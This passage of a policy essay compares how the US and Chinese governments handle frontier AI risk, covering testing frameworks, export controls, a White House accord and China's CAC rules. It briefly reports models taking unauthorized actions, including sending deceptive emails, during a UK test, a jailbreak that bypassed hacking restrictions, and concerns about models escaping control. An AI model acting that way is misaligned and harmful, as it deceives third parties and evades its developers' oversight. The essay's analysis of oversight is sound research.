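| Treasury | Form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to find software flaws and distribute repairs | 30 days |
| CISA | Issue binding directives on the defense of civilian federal systems, and help local authorities and infrastructure operators get security tools | 30 days |
| NSA, Treasury and CISA | Develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for early access | 60 days |
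| NSA director | Decide which models count as "covered frontier models" | None given |
| Commerce, through NIST | Advise on the tests and the framework | 60 days |

CISA's directives bind federal agencies, not AI companies. Gold Eagle, the vulnerability program the White House began in July, appears to be all or part of the Treasury's clearinghouse.

The order does not mention the center. Even NIST's advisory role was a late addition. The White House added the Commerce Secretary to the order after a draft in May, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Arvind Raman, who runs both NIST and the center, can pass on what the center's testers have learned, but the three agencies don't have to follow his advice.

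The order was a victory for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who had wanted security to count for more in testing, according to a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The center's May announcement of new testing agreements had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website because White House officials told the center to remove it while they finished the order, the Journal's sources said.

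The order moved power to stronger agencies only for cyber risk. The classified tests measure "advanced cyber capabilities," and a model that crosses a threshold on them becomes a covered frontier model. A model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The order doesn't mention loss of control either, although a model that can break into networks would also be better at escaping from its developer.

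Rivalry explains the NSA's role quite well, since the agency might want early access to these models for its own hacking, but it explains the defensive tasks less well. The order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A government interested only in attacking foreign networks would have little reason to share its best tools with them. The order is therefore fairly good evidence that officials believe AI-assisted cyberattacks are a serious danger.

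### The unpublished framework

The three agencies finished the framework for early access by August 1, on schedule, a White House official told Semafor. Officials presented it to leading AI companies on August 4 but did not plan to publish it, as Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported. Most of what outsiders know comes from people familiar with the briefing:

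- The framework covers closed models, meaning those whose developers don't release them for download, if they are state of the art and pose national security risks. Officials had not clearly defined either condition.
- Developers should submit a model in a form close to the one they plan to launch.
- Several officials, rather than a single agency, run the review.
- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs access to it in detail, and the developer's own employees have limited access.

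The limit on employees could be important for loss of control, because a company might lose control of a model it uses internally before release. An unreleased OpenAI model was involved in the July attack on Hugging Face. However, a review that starts with a nearly finished model comes late, because the developer may already have used earlier versions for months. The framework is also voluntary, so developers can decline the review.

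The framework appears to exclude open-weight models. Semafor's *View*, an opinion article, cites a Politico report that the vetting would apply only to the best American products. These exclusions make the framework less useful against misuse, because nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The US center partly makes up for this by testing Chinese open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 after their release.

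The White House had still not released the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested records and then sued federal agencies, Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The government soon produced 132 pages. The AI critic Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the pages revealed the framework only "very partly."

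Congress is not guaranteed information about the process. Hickok (2026) pointed out in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for lawmakers.

Some secrecy is reasonable, since an adversary who knew the tests could learn which attacks the government can't detect. But the government could publish the threshold for review while keeping the tests classified. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) compared this to encryption export rules, which publicly specified key lengths so that companies knew when the rules applied.

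A government can also publish alarming results, as Britain has. By early August its institute had disclosed that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during its tests, including sending deceptive emails. The institute had given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards. It attributed the actions to a few connected behaviors rather than treating them as 19 separate incidents.

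Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the NSA has delayed dangerous models or approved everything it has seen. The Semafor article suggests there may be little to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe. According to the article, the reviews are mainly useful for giving the government advance notice of what new models can do, which would help it with both cyber defense and attack.

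### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration issued Anthropic an export control directive that barred foreign nationals from using two frontier models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to comply, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

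A US official confirmed that the directive came from the Commerce Department, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig described it as the first known use of export controls of this kind. Fortune (2026) reported that the government relaxed the controls at the end of June. De Mooy counted 19 days of shutdown. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 also had a restricted rollout for two weeks that summer.

The shutdown is the best evidence that Washington can stop a frontier model when it wants to. Trump's order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing, but it left other laws in place, including those on export controls. The shutdown also interrupted the business of a leading American developer, which a government interested only in beating China would normally avoid.

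The government's motives are less clear. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak that bypassed Fable's restrictions on hacking. The company argued that the technique had found only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find, but it had an interest in playing down the danger. Officials gave Anthropic only verbal evidence. They were already in a dispute with the company, so they might not have shut down a competitor's model over the same jailbreak.

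The US center had little influence on the decision. Transformer reported that the center's staff seem to have tested the model days before the shutdown and that its director, Chris Fall, was briefed on the model's abilities. But the outcome depended on a struggle among Trump's advisers, cabinet members and several business leaders. The government would probably have given the testers' findings more weight if it had trusted them.

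Export controls are also poorly suited to addressing loss of control, because they limit who may use a model rather than what it does. If Fable had started to resist its developer's instructions, the June directive would still have let Anthropic's American employees run it.

After June, companies had reason to doubt that the government's early-access framework was entirely voluntary. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a "de facto licensing regime." De Mooy thought that developers probably cooperated because resisting would be worse for them. The government therefore has more power over developers than the US center's lack of authority suggests. But nothing obliges it to use that power, and no public rule specifies which test result would lead to another shutdown.

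### Control of the government's own AI systems

The US military and intelligence agencies have stricter instructions for the AI they use themselves. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump issued in June, requires these systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable." It defines controllability as the ability to monitor what a system does and correct it when necessary, which is close to the opposite of loss of control.

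The memorandum requires the agencies to make research on controllability a priority. It gave the director of national intelligence and the Pentagon, acting through the NSA, 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI systems. It also calls for a test range for national security uses, if money is available, and for joint exercises with willing companies to find weaknesses in AI systems by attacking them.

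This is more explicit than anything in the US center's mission, but it doesn't require AI companies to keep their commercial models under control. The memorandum is also partly about control by companies, since it requires agencies to ensure that no vendor can disable a system or substantially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. A developer's ability to switch off a malfunctioning AI system could be a useful safeguard, so the military would need a reliable switch of its own.

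Trump did not address the memorandum to the Commerce Secretary. The agencies may publish their test methods "where appropriate," and a separate annex is classified, so outsiders may never learn how well the government can control its own systems.

### The White House accord and its deadlines

Loss of control in commercial models comes up more directly in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed on September 29, 2026. The one-page agreement has four layers, according to the Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*:

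1. Each company monitors its models during training and use, for risks that include cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes problems.
3. Outside auditors or evaluators examine the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board reviews the reports.

The first layer should also prevent models from hacking or gaining unintended access to technical systems, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) explains. That would cover a model that broke out of a test environment, even if no human had told it to. The accord also covers training, which takes place before the government's early-access review begins.

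The accord had no public timetable for two months. On December 3, members of the administration's AI task force met company representatives and announced dates, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for internal controls |
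| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The December announcement is an improvement because the public can now check whether each company has hired an auditor by the end of the year. The White House also said the controls should monitor models' alignment, meaning whether they act as their developers intend, to keep the models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways.

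Trump calls the accord "morally binding," but it has no legal force. The companies write their own standards and choose and pay their auditors, so a company could meet every deadline with an auditor who asked few questions. The House discussion draft from June would instead have the US center license the auditors and let the government fine companies.

As of November, the administration had also not explained how it would monitor compliance, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The December dates set when companies should act, but not who in the government would examine their work. The US center's staff are an obvious choice because they already test models from most signatories.

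The accord required almost nothing of the government, so it is weak evidence of commitment. But it shows that the administration now considers unintended behavior by AI systems important enough for the president to raise with the companies' leaders, after a summer of incidents that made the subject hard to avoid.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on October 4, 2026. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* names three other leaders: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

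The members also include Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice take part from outside the government. None of the members named in these reports works for the Commerce Department or the US center.

The force has 120 days to report to Trump on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of too much regulation. If the period began with the announcement, the report is due on February 1, 2027. The force's charter reportedly also lists biosecurity and dangers to infrastructure, such as the water supply, as subjects to study.

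Under its charter, the force will reportedly consider whether AI developers should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards. Such a duty would be a real constraint on companies. It would help officials learn of a loss of control early, although they would still need the power to respond.

At its first meeting, later in October, the task force chose cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability" as its main risk areas, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. It decided to commission a study from the president's council of science advisers and to develop ways for companies to warn the government of incidents. It did not discuss new laws or rules.

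The force has no publicly known budget and no known authority over companies. In early October, El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing that gave the force a role in enforcing the accord. The December meeting suggests that the force has since taken on some responsibility for following up, but organizing meetings doesn't necessarily come with the power to punish a company for missing a deadline.

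Its leaders also run other agencies with real powers. Ferguson's commission, for example, can investigate companies for deceptive claims, and Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* describes an interview in which Kupor promised that the government won't "sit around and wait" for companies to vouch for their own work. He also opposed a broad slowdown, because other countries would continue to advance.

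The members' seniority is better evidence of concern than the force's powers, because a vice president and an intelligence chief have little time to spare. But frontier risk is only part of their assignment. Trump also wants the force to keep America ahead in AI, and the home page of the White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* is about winning a race. The initiatives listed there are mostly about education, a student competition and scientific research.

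### The Cyberspace Administration's power over AI services

Chinese agencies with binding powers regulated AI well before CnAISDA existed. The most important is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which oversees the security assessment and filing of generative AI. Developers must file information about AI systems they offer to the public, a process lawyers call "dual filing" because it covers both the algorithm and the service.

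According to a legal guide, Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), the developer has to disclose eight things:

- its system for managing risks
- data protection
- technical documentation
- record keeping
- transparency and explainability
- human oversight
- assessments of robustness, accuracy and cybersecurity
- content moderation

Only the last item is explicitly about content, but politics is more important than the list suggests. The guide also mentions required controls on prohibited or sensitive content and mechanisms to promote "positive energy," a Party phrase for uplifting and politically acceptable material. This continues the focus of the rules from 2021 to 2023.

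Some of the assessment could still help with frontier risk. A model that resists attempts to obtain banned political material may also be harder to trick into giving instructions for a weapon, and human oversight is relevant to loss of control. But the guide's list does not include a test of whether a model can help make a pathogen, deceive its operators or copy itself to another computer, and a chatbot with excellent political filters could still be dangerous in all three ways.

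The filing duty also covers only services offered to the public, so a company could use a powerful model internally without filing it. This is a serious gap in protection against loss of control, and the American framework for early access has the same gap.

Developers in China must go through a routine CAC process before they offer an AI service to the public, and no American agency has an equivalent. If Chinese leaders decided that frontier risk was urgent, the CAC could add tests for it to that process. The American government would have to pass a law, stretch its export controls again or persuade the companies to accept tests. China therefore has considerable capacity to regulate frontier risk, but so far it has used it mainly for other purposes.

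### Loss of control in Framework 2.0

China's most detailed official treatment of frontier risk is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a technical document released on September 15, 2025. A national cybersecurity center prepared it with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance. The first version, from September 2024, had already mentioned AI beyond human control, but only as an extreme possibility.

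The second version of the framework is far more practical. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* counts more than 30 measures for different stages of a system's life. These include ways to return to an earlier version of a model and "kill switches" to shut a system down. According to a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2025), a new appendix on trustworthy AI puts loss of control first and calls for a system of human control.

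The framework also warns that extremists and terrorists could misuse AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and it recommends that developers exclude sensitive data on these subjects from training. This addresses a frontier risk early, because a model that never learned a dangerous technique is harder to misuse than one that only refuses to describe it.

Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is a member of CnAISDA, called the new approach a "major leap." In a commentary on the CAC's website, reported by China Daily, he wrote that the framework was meant to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. The CAC didn't have to publish the commentary, so its decision to do so is modest evidence that it takes the subject seriously, or at least wants Chinese developers to.

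However, the framework is not binding, so a developer could ignore its advice on kill switches without breaking any rule in the framework itself. Geopolitechs calls it an "instruction manual" and notes that the CAC has been slow to issue new binding rules since those on generative AI. The framework could eventually become the basis for such rules, which may be the intent.

Officials would first have to define what they want to prevent. In January 2026, Fu Ying's center at Tsinghua, CISS, reported in *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* that Chinese writing on AI has no established definition of loss of control, and that writers generally use the term to mean the absence of control. A regulator would need a more exact definition, such as a model's ability to keep running after an operator has tried to stop it.

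### The benchmark of July 2026

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology is developing its own safety benchmark for AI models. On July 13, 2026, a research center under the ministry invited companies and experts to help build it, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). The center said that existing frameworks were inadequate and that industry needed a standard testing platform.

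The benchmark will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, with 31 risks in five categories. Automated tools will give models unusual inputs and stress-test them under human supervision. The stated aims include reducing false answers, data leaks and jailbreaks.

Biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control are not among the six headings, though some of the 31 risks may concern them. In AI safety research, "value alignment" usually means that a system pursues the goals people want it to pursue, but a Chinese ministry could also mean agreement with official values. The search for partners on the benchmark was still under way in July, so the benchmark shows what the ministry plans to measure rather than what China has tested.

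A separate Chinese evaluation comes closer to testing for frontier misuse. Dongbi Tech Data and a school at Shanghai University of Finance and Economics put 313 high-risk science and technology questions to 38 Chinese and foreign models, according to the state newspaper Global Times (2026). No regulator is known to have used the results. The ministry's benchmark may matter more, because developers have more reason to care about a ministry's tests.

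### Promised systems and existing ones

Chinese leaders called for systems to control AI risk at the Third Plenum in July 2024 and again at the Politburo's study session in April 2025. The State Council later repeated the Politburo's call for monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response in its guidelines for "AI Plus," a program to spread AI through the economy.

When Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he called for a just system of global governance and for human wisdom and international consensus to guide AI, according to Global Times. The speech confirms that AI governance matters to Xi, but its appeal for consensus doesn't commit China to testing or limiting its own frontier models.

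In September 2026, Minister of State Security Chen Yixin called in a CAC magazine article for the "swift establishment" of a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). The wording implies that, two years after the plenum, he did not think China had such a system.

Chen Yixin warned that hostile forces were using AI to spread political rumors, which he called a direct threat to China's "political, institutional and ideological security." He also warned that AI makes it easier to find weaknesses in computer systems and write malicious software. The second warning concerns a frontier risk and comes from the head of a powerful agency. But an American intelligence chief might say much the same, and a security ministry has its own reasons to want more control over AI.

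| Promised mechanism | Where it comes from | Known position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision and regulation of AI safety | Third Plenum, 2024 | Binding filing of public AI services, which began before the plenum |
| Monitoring, warnings and emergency response | Politburo session, 2025, and "AI Plus" guidelines | No working national system for frontier models is publicly known |
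| Human control and kill switches | Framework 2.0, 2025 | Detailed but nonbinding advice |
| Standard safety tests | Industry ministry, 2026 | Benchmark under development in July |
| Comprehensive risk control | Minister of State Security, 2026 | A public call for action |

The promises still have some value, because officials below the leadership often need a phrase from a Party document to justify new work. Framework 2.0 also shows that broad concern has led to specific technical advice. But more than two years is a long time to wait for binding measures from a government that regulated deepfakes and generative AI in successive years.

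### How far the objection succeeds

The objection largely holds for cyber misuse in the United States. The NSA has the expertise, the Treasury and CISA have operational tasks, and the Commerce Department has shown that it can force a model off the market. The US center's small budget is therefore poor evidence that the government ignores AI-assisted hacking. Senator Ted Budd, who wanted the center to keep publishing, praised the NSA's cyber expertise in his June letter and asked for the center and the agency to work together.

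The objection is much weaker for biological and chemical misuse. Other departments have specialists in these weapons, and the accord covers both dangers, but no stronger agency is known to have taken over testing commercial models for them. The center's voluntary tests remain the main public evidence of such work, so its lack of money and authority is still evidence against the government taking these risks seriously. The administration relies on companies to police themselves on loss of control, except in systems that the military and intelligence agencies use.

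In China, CnAISDA never had any power, so none moved away from it. The objection explains why Beijing saw no need to give it any, but it doesn't show that the CAC or the ministries are using their own powers against frontier risk. Their binding rules mostly concern other problems, and their best work on loss of control is non-binding advice to companies.

Secrecy limits this finding more for China than for the United States. The American government has announced that it runs secret tests of frontier models' cyber abilities, so outsiders know the program exists even if they can't judge its results. China's Ministry of State Security could have a similar program, and the minister's interest in AI-written malware makes that plausible. But without an announcement, a budget or a leaked document, outsiders can't tell whether one exists.
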